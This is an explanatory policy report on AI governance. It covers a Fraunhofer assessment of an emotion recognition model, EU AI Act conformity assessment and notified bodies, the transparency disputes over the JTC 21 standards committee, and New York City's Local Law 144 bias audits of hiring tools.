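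The rebuilt model was trained on two public collections of photographs, sorted into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It classified 53.88 per cent of the validation images correctly, and the existing documentation reported little beyond such accuracy figures. The researchers also measured the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. This was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of an even split. The entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four answers of ln 4, or about 1.386.

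The photographs also came without information on race, gender or age, so nobody could compare groups. The researchers estimated these characteristics with a program called FairFace and found that white faces dominated the collection.

They then added a third set of photographs and trained a much larger network, giving more weight to the rarer emotions. They also altered copies of the images to imitate dim light, blur, head coverings and hair across the face.

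| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, without altered copies | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Adjustable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model was right for 69.78 per cent of female faces and 66.22 per cent of male faces. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for white people, 67 per cent for Asian people and 62 per cent for African-American people. It fell to 54.89 per cent on blurred images and 45.61 per cent for people aged 70 or over. The researchers concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue's requirements on reliability and fairness.

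### How much the result proves

The exercise uncovered a weakness that was not apparent from the paperwork, and it gave the researchers a reason to collect data they would not otherwise have had. The two accuracy figures are less conclusive than the verdict because they come from different sets of photographs, so part of the 14-point improvement may reflect easier images.

A reliable model should be about as confident as it is accurate, so higher confidence isn't always better. If the improved model's confidence and accuracy figures cover the same images, it is about ten points too confident, whereas the old model was not nearly confident enough. The old model's training rewarded only the direction of its outputs and ignored their size, which may partly explain its low confidence.

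The minimum accuracy was 60 per cent, and Autischer and colleagues do not explain why. They also call the largest gap between racial groups, 7.85 points, acceptable without giving a limit.

The result for older people is the hardest to reconcile with a pass. It is more than 22 points below the average and well under the 60 per cent minimum. The researchers list it as a known limitation because they found no further training data and older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that a developer would have to fix it before certifying the system for other settings. But people over 70 do go to art exhibitions, and an independent assessor might not have accepted the researchers' reasons.

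Accuracy is also a limited measure here. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label on a photograph, but a person can look calm while feeling afraid.

### Why it was not a legal assessment

Autischer and colleagues say they did not establish compliance with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Completing it is also not one of the procedures in Article 43, which end with the provider signing an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

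Commercial certificates have the same limit. TÜV SÜD offers a voluntary assessment of AI products against the Act's requirements, but its announcement on PresseBox says the certificate does not replace the declaration or entitle a manufacturer to use the CE marking.

A provider first has to find out whether its use of emotion recognition is legal. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. Software that infers a customer's mood from a typed complaint is therefore outside the definition. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. An interview tool that scored applicants' facial expressions for enthusiasm would probably be banned, and passing a conformity assessment would not make it lawful.

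Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Autischer and colleagues place the art installation in this category. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but an exhibitor showing RIOT to the public could hardly rely on that exemption. Under Article 50, the exhibitor would also have to tell visitors that the system was operating.

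### The two routes in Article 43

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the conformity assessment procedures after the July amendments. A provider either assesses its own system, which the Act calls internal control, or involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

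| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| The same systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and public benefits | Internal control |
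| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Procedure in the product law, extended to the AI Act's requirements |

Internal control, described in Annex VI, involves only the provider. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that the system's design, development and monitoring match the documentation.

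Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the uses in Annex III. It must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. The provider can choose any notified body, except that a market surveillance authority takes on this role for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

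The amendments created another exception. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission should carry out the assessment if a system requires third-party assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it. This could apply to a company that builds an emotion recognition system on its own general-purpose model.

The delay in the standards therefore affects biometric systems differently from hiring software. If EN 18286, on quality management, is still the only cited standard when the duties begin in December 2027, a company selling emotion recognition will need a notified body to assess its system. The maker of the hiring software can assess its own product with or without standards.

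Once the standards are available, the same company can apply them and no longer need the notified body. This is a reasonable reward if the standards are demanding. But if they let the provider decide the acceptable error rate, as the current drafts suggest, a company could set its own limit and then certify its own compliance. The Fraunhofer trial shows how easily well-meaning developers can pass their own system.

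The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III, including hiring. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Outside assessment has its own weaknesses. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note the criticism that private assessors have contracts with the providers they examine. An assessor who only reads documents could also have missed the problem with the emotion model's confidence. Annex VII partly addresses this with its rule that the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". BSI (2026) stresses this rule in a position paper on the amendments and warns against letting simpler designation procedures weaken it.

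### From the technical file to the CE marking

Whichever route applies, the provider needs technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV. For RIOT, this would include the purpose of the installation, how the developers built and trained the model, the performance measures and why they are suitable, and the arrangements for human control. The documentation must also cover risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied and the monitoring plan. The researchers published their code, documentation and test results, which would supply a useful part of the required material.

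The provider then draws up the EU declaration of conformity, in which it states that the system meets the requirements and takes responsibility for that compliance. It must keep the declaration available to authorities for 10 years.

The provider then adds the CE marking, the sign of conformity also used on toys and electrical goods. Software supplied online carries a digital version, which people must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so buyers can tell whether an outsider was involved. The marking on hiring software will normally have no number, because the provider does the assessment.

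Before release, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use a listed high-risk system must register their use of it. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A provider must register a system whose use appears in Annex III even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk.

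### Too few notified bodies, or none

It is unclear whether any organisation had become a notified body under the AI Act by December 2026, though the available evidence suggests few or none had. The Act's rules on designating these bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but member states first need authorities to apply them. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that it was clear who the national authorities were in 9 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6.

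In March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which providers may need a notified body. But DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) concerns only accreditation. A member state must still designate the company and inform the Commission and the other member states. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that a body may act as a notified body only after this step.

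Time is short for assessing medical devices. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expects that designation procedures under the AI Act might start in early 2027. That would leave well under two years to designate the bodies and assess the products before the duties begin in August 2028. Legislators have given existing notified bodies for these products a temporary power to assess AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This helps manufacturers who want an early assessment, but it ends in January 2028, about half a year before the duties begin.

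### Rules for assessment schemes

A catalogue of questions becomes a certification scheme only when it also has rules on who may assess, what evidence is enough, how to settle disputes and what happens after an update. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18285 on this subject. According to StandICT.eu, the draft sets out procedures for assessing AI systems and matches them to the stages of a system's life. It is intended mainly for organisations that design and run certification schemes.

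SC 42 is working on a similar document, ISO/IEC 42107. ETUC reported in February 2026 that national members had approved an early committee draft, with comments. The draft offers a high-level framework and guidance for developing schemes, so a scheme owner could use it to build a certification scheme from something like the Fraunhofer catalogue. Someone would still have to decide whether 60 per cent accuracy is enough. ETUC also reported a ballot on a more specific project, ISO/IEC 26582, which would set requirements for assessing whether an AI system functions correctly.

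### When an update makes a new system

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example. If the original emotion model had passed a legal assessment, its successor would almost certainly have needed another, because it had a new structure and well over 100 times as many parameters.

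Smaller updates are harder to judge. Retraining the model on more photographs of older people might improve its results for that group but worsen them for others. The provider must decide whether such an update affects compliance, and has a financial reason to conclude that it doesn't.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a more systematic test. A provider would define a system by its function and a "trustworthiness profile", meaning documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, safety and fairness. It would then combine its measurements of these properties into a single level, such as high, medium or low. Only a move from one level to another would prompt a reassessment.

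Ferrario argues that watching each measure separately would raise too many alarms. Car safety ratings, which condense many tests into a few stars, serve as a model. Under the proposal, providers would also find it harder to insist that nothing important had changed, because they would have declared their measures and boundaries in advance.

The weak point is how to combine the measures. Ferrario lets each provider choose the weights, as long as the provider declares and justifies them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update raises the emotion model's overall accuracy but lowers its accuracy for African-American faces, and that the boundary between two levels is 64.

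| | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68 | 71 |
| Accuracy for African-American faces | 62 | 54 |
| Score with weights of 80 and 20 per cent | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Score with equal weights | 65.0 | 62.5 |

The update crosses the boundary and triggers a reassessment only with equal weights; with the other weights, the score rises. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one respect may be tolerable if the others remain high, but the AI Act does not let a provider offset poor data governance with excellent cybersecurity.

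The level can also change without a software update. If an exhibition attracts an older audience than expected, the emotion model's accuracy will fall. Under the Act this is not a modification, though the provider may have to correct the system. Ferrario's paper is explicitly conceptual, so nobody has yet shown that such levels would identify the updates that matter.

Ferrario also asks when two copies or versions count as the same system, for which the Act has no clear test. If authorities find a fault in one product, they need to know whether it also affects a version that another company sells under a different name. Autischer and colleagues made a similar judgement in the Fraunhofer trial when they treated their rebuilt model as equivalent to EmoPy because its results were similar, though they acknowledged that the two might behave differently in unusual cases. Similar results were enough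 for studying an assessment method, but an authority deciding whether to withdraw a product would need stronger evidence.

Ferrario's levels would be safer as an additional warning than as the only trigger for reassessment. A provider could set a separate minimum for each legal requirement and each group of people at risk, and reassess the system whenever an update meant it fell below any of these minimums. In the example, a minimum of 60 per cent for every group would have stopped the update, whatever the weights.

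## Who writes the standards and who can read them

The experts in JTC 21 determine how much a provider must prove and how much it may decide for itself. CEN and CENELEC publish neither a list of these experts nor the minutes of their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case (1974/2025/MIK) on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the European Commission, but suggested that it press for more transparency.

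### The complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes standards bodies that are heavily skewed towards the tech industry, with companies writing rules for their own products. The group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that earlier harmonised standards dealt with technical matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights, transparency and fairness.

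In May 2025 the group used the EU's law on access to documents to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations. It also asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management. In August the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

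By then the group had gone to the Ombudsman. The group wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The rules would make the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents public, require consultants to name their clients, and require the Commission to improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk AI, as well as technical ones. She also questioned the European Commission's statement in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it was not responsible for what the two bodies write or how they write it.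 She found this position difficult to reconcile with recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

### Two judgments on standards as law

In the older case, cracks appeared in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone under the floors and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written.

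In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had drafted it, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference. The Court also expected "detailed monitoring" from the Commission. A national court that is unsure what a clause of EN 18286 means can therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice, as it would with an article of the AI Act.

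The second case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. Under the access law, the Commission must withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

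In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing the toy standards, because the rule of law requires free access to the law and the standards were part of it. The Commission therefore had to disclose them even though CEN sells them.

### Whether the public can see drafts and minutes

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that the second judgment does not cover unfinished work. It said that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only through citation, since a draft gives nobody a presumption of conformity, and that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never have legal effects. It concluded that the judgment creates no public interest in disclosing any of this material, and that the Commission must refuse requests because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

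The argument about legal status is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The access law allows for any overriding public interest in disclosure, and there may be others besides the one in *Public.Resource.Org*. The European Ombudsman makes a similar point in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A reader who wants to influence a standard also needs the documents before it is cited, while the text can still be changed.

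The public enquiry partly meets this need, since anyone can then comment on the draft. But the draft does not show which proposals the committee rejected. The 2025 draft of EN 18286, for example, only recommends that providers consider consulting affected people about fundamental rights. An outsider cannot find out whether anyone proposed a firm requirement, or who opposed it.

The European Commission said it did not hold the minutes, though it had written in January 2025 that they go onto an internal online platform after each meeting, with the names of those present. Five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few of their colleagues, have access to the JTC 21 folders there. The access law applies only to documents that an institution holds, so these officials can read minutes that the public cannot obtain from them.

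Even the officials cannot look up an expert's employer. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person, so if the Irish body appointed an employee of an American software company, that person would appear as an Irish expert. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

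The European Commission rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. A company that sells AI could hardly declare this, so JTC 21 would lose much of its technical expertise under the same rule. This is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer can state who employs her and carry on drafting.

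About publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. That concern is reasonable for working drafts, which contain text they will later sell, but much weaker for a list of the experts' employers. The Commission had also cited data protection, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming the experts.

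### What the Ombudsman decided

The European Ombudsman's decision, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), is fairly favourable to the Commission. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society participation.

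The Commission changed its position during the inquiry. It recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said that its earlier denial of responsibility had concerned technical content. That is a generous reading of the denial, which also mentioned how the standards bodies work.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration but stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She asked the Commission to use the means at its disposal to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. The press release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), puts this request in its headline and mentions the finding later.

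The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The effect of her suggestions therefore depends on whether the Commission is willing to press CEN and CENELEC, whose work it urgently needs. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

### Paying to read a standard

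Anyone can read the AI Act for free, but companies normally buy the standards from national standards bodies, whose prices differ. *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*, Fortuna's Euronews article on the 2024 judgment, quotes Michael Veale of University College London as saying that the full set of standards for one law can cost hundreds of euros. A provider of high-risk AI may eventually need at least nine European standards: EN 18286, the risk management standard, the five parts on trustworthiness, and the two on bias and datasets.

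Because the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, the reasoning in *Public.Resource.Org* should apply to it, and anyone should be able to request a free copy from the Commission. Requesting a copy is slower than buying one. In another request for standards, the applicant first wrote on 31 May 2024, and in November the applicant's lawyer was still asking the Commission to reconsider its answer (European Commission, 2025).

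Copyright can also limit what people do with a free copy of a standard. According to Fortuna, CEN and CENELEC responded to the judgment by stressing that harmonised standards remain under copyright. A trade union could therefore read EN 18286 and advise its members on it, but might infringe copyright if it posted the full text on its website.

The lawyers for the two non-profits predicted that the judgment would force a "full reset" of European standardisation, because nobody would pay for documents that the Commission had to give away. That had not happened by December 2026. Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University expected the judgment to affect the funding of CEN and CENELEC, which comes partly from sales. If sales collapsed, large companies would probably have to replace the lost income unless the EU did. Free access could then let more people read the standards while making the organisations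 that write them more dependent on industry.

### Two counts of JTC 21

The complaint bases its claim of industry dominance on a count of individual JTC 21 members. Euronews (2025) reports that the campaign group identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. They included four people each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least three from Google. Civil society made up 9 per cent, or about 13 people. In January 2025 the European Commission had no official statistics, but acknowledged that industry still held the majority.

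A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission relied on a spring 2025 survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness.

| | Campaign group's count | JTC 21 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143 participants whom the group identified | 146 respondents out of 195 eligible |
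| Main result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from outside industry |
| Who assigned the categories | The campaign group | The respondents, in a questionnaire |

In January 2025 the Commission put the number of registered experts on the committee at more than 200. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives a figure of over 300. Some lists may include people who registered but rarely attend.

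The survey had a high response rate, 75 per cent, but ETUC cautions that the results may not be representative. Suppose 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry. People from outside industry would then make up 38 per cent of the 195 people surveyed if all 49 who did not answer worked for companies, and 63 per cent if none of them did. The survey therefore cannot establish who had the majority. The survey also included observers, who take part in discussions but cannot vote.

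The categories may matter even more. A self-employed consultant who advises software companies could count as industry for the campaign group and as an "independent" in the survey. Moving all 24 consultancy representatives out of the industry category would cut the campaign group's own figure from 55 to 38 per cent, so both sides could be describing much the same committee. Neither count can be trusted on this point unless consultants disclose their clients, which makes the demand for disclosure the most useful part of the complaint.

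A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and draft text in between, while a charity may send someone for a few hours a month. But companies have no vote on the finished standard. A better measure would be whose comments changed the text, but finding that out would require the committee's records.

### The organisations that the EU pays to take part

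Four organisations that meet the criteria in Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012 receive EU grants for representing particular interests in standard-setting. The amounts below, from the European Commission, are yearly averages for all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | Leads Working Group 2, on risk, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
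| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | Mainly follows the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

These positions carry some influence. An organisation for small firms led Working Group 2, which produced EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with legal effect. But small firms also sell AI and may want lighter duties, so this does not necessarily give the people affected by AI more influence. Other groups take part without this status, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

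The four grants total about €4.2 million a year and must cover many committees. CEN-CENELEC's *Inclusive Standardization* (2024) puts ECOS's participation at technical level at 202 in CEN and 93 in CENELEC, the highest total of the four. ECOS mostly watches JTC 21, which is understandable given its other work, especially as none of the requested AI standards covers energy use. But environmental interests will have little say if the Commission does request a standard that does.

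The European Commission says its grants offset most of these organisations' costs, but acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part, and a shortage of people who know how standard-setting works. They also have no vote on whether to adopt a standard. ANEC can persuade a working group to add a requirement for consumers, but if the final text leaves it out, ANEC has to win over national standards bodies.

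### Whether committees may make value choices

In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make the interpretive decisions that rights require. Adding experts in fundamental rights would improve their expertise but not their legitimacy, because committee members would still be unelected.

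The Commission regards standards as technical detail. It replies that companies must help write them because they know the technology and will be the main users. It adds that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in this work than in other product safety work.

*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* takes a position between these two. It accepts that democracies can delegate decisions to experts, as they do in central banking, but objects to corporate dominance of standards bodies, their lack of transparency and the high cost of taking part. This view seems the most convincing. The governors of the European Central Bank make decisions that put some people out of work, but the public knows their names and can read accounts of their discussions. JTC 21's decisions may affect who gets a job interview, but it provides neither the names of the people who make them nor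 accounts of their discussions.

The Commission reviews each standard and can refuse to cite it, which is one of several checks that supporters of the current system can point to. It takes this power seriously enough to have examined all the drafts in February 2025. But its review only establishes whether a text satisfies the law, and several different limits on unequal treatment might do so. The Commission has also been urging CEN and CENELEC to work faster, which gives it a reason not to send back a text that is merely disappointing.

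After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection. The Commission rules on the objection, so the objector has to persuade the institution that approved the standard. A rejected job applicant cannot object herself and would need a government or the Parliament to do it for her.

She can go to court, and since *James Elliott Construction* a national judge can ask the Court of Justice what the standard means. That helps if the dispute is about the standard's wording. If the standard lets the provider set and justify its own limit, the Court can say how good the justification must be, but the standard contains no limit for the Court to interpret.

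All these checks come late and depend on somebody noticing a problem. Publishing the experts' affiliations and the committee's responses to comments would take little effort and make the checks more effective. A government considering an objection could then see whether the committee rejected a stricter rule because nobody could test it or because the companies that would have to follow it opposed it.

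## New York's bias audits and state laws that name voluntary frameworks

In November 2021, without waiting for a standards committee, New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. A city department then wrote the formulas for the audit. Colorado and Texas instead wrote a federal agency's existing voluntary guidance into their statutes as a benchmark for how carefully a company manages AI, though the agency had not drafted it as a legal test.

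### Which tools and employers the New York law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the quoted phrase narrowly in its 2023 final rules. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

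If an employer draws up a shortlist by giving the hiring software's score 30 per cent of the weight, and experience and a written test 35 per cent each, the law does not cover the software. A competitor that gives the same score 40 per cent and the other two criteria 30 per cent each needs an audit.

DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains when the law applies. The law covers jobs located at an office in the city at least part of the time, fully remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city. Early screening counts as an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Searching a database for people who have not applied for a particular job does not count.

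The employer or agency must arrange the audit, not the company that made the software. A city can regulate employers within its borders much more easily than software developers elsewhere. But an employer that rents its hiring software usually cannot see the training data or the code, so it may have to get what the auditor needs from the developer.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must be independent. This rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the developer during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. A developer may still commission an audit of its own product and pass the results to its customers. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the law does not require them to have accreditation or any particular experience.

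For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates two figures for each category:

- Selection rate = people in the category whom the tool selects ÷ people in the category who applied
- Impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories used in federal reporting, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit does not cover age or disability.

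In one example in the city's final rules, a tool screens 2,571 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. The results look slightly worse when sex and race are combined, with a ratio of 0.789 for Native American women. That ratio is based on only 7 selections among 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the example, this would remove the only ratio below 0.8. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

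Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. DCWP first proposed comparing average scores, but the ratio of two averages depends on the scale. If one group averages 40 points and another 80, the ratio is 0.50. Adding 100 points to everybody's score would raise it to 0.78 without changing anyone's rank. The final rules instead use a scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

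Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median solves the problem of scale but can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 come from one group, the selection rates are 18 and 2 per cent, a ratio of 0.11.

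The data should come from actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, and an auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for the audit to be statistically significant. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose. It forbids auditors from using software to infer race or sex, which the researchers in the Fraunhofer trial did with their photographs.

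These rules are more specific about bias than anything in the European drafts, but they leave much to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it. It is also unclear whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

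### A published number without a pass mark

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

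Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and a general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The city's rules expressly do not require an employer to offer an alternative, although disability law may. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as a right to opt out.

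The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. According to DCWP, employers do not have to act on the audit results, though discrimination law still applies. In the city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure would have met its duty under Local Law 144 and could keep using the tool unless another law prohibited it.

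Many readers of these audits nevertheless look for ratios below 0.8. This threshold, the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

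A ratio below 0.8 therefore gives a regulator a reason to look more closely, but a ratio on either side of that threshold does not establish whether the employer broke the law. A federal investigator applying the guidelines would probably look more closely at the software in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 0.64, but Local Law 144 would not prohibit its use.

### What employers had posted

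The law depends on employers publishing their audits, and few appear to have done so. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

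| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email, and the sample leans towards professional jobs. Even so, the posting rate is very low for a law on such common software.

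The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool. Others may use one but give its score too little weight to bring it within the rules, like the employer in the 30 per cent example. An outsider cannot tell these employers from one that has ignored the law, because the weights are internal. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which is a legal way to comply.

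Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that publish an audit, but they cannot calculate what share of covered employers these are, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. DCWP could reduce the uncertainty by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to register it and state how much weight it gives the score. An employer claiming to be out of scope would then at least have made a statement that somebody could check.

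### What the published audits contain

Nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Low ratios may be more common in unpublished audits, because a low ratio can help a rejected applicant's lawyer and the city gives employers no legal protection for disclosing it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why.

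Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published by early November 2024, and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an audit covering every category has 23 ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53 per cent.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If a group had *n* known applicants, *s* of whom were selected, and all *x* unknown applicants also belonged to it, its selection rate would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

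If a group has 50 applicants of known race, 20 of them selected, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.50, the published impact ratio is 0.80. If another 30 applicants of unknown race all belonged to this group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.25, depending on how many of them were selected. Under the same assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the applicants of unknown race are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they are instead distributed in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share falls to 28 per cent.

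Some of the audits contained almost no information about the tool. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores usually produce similar selection rates for large groups, whatever the real software does.

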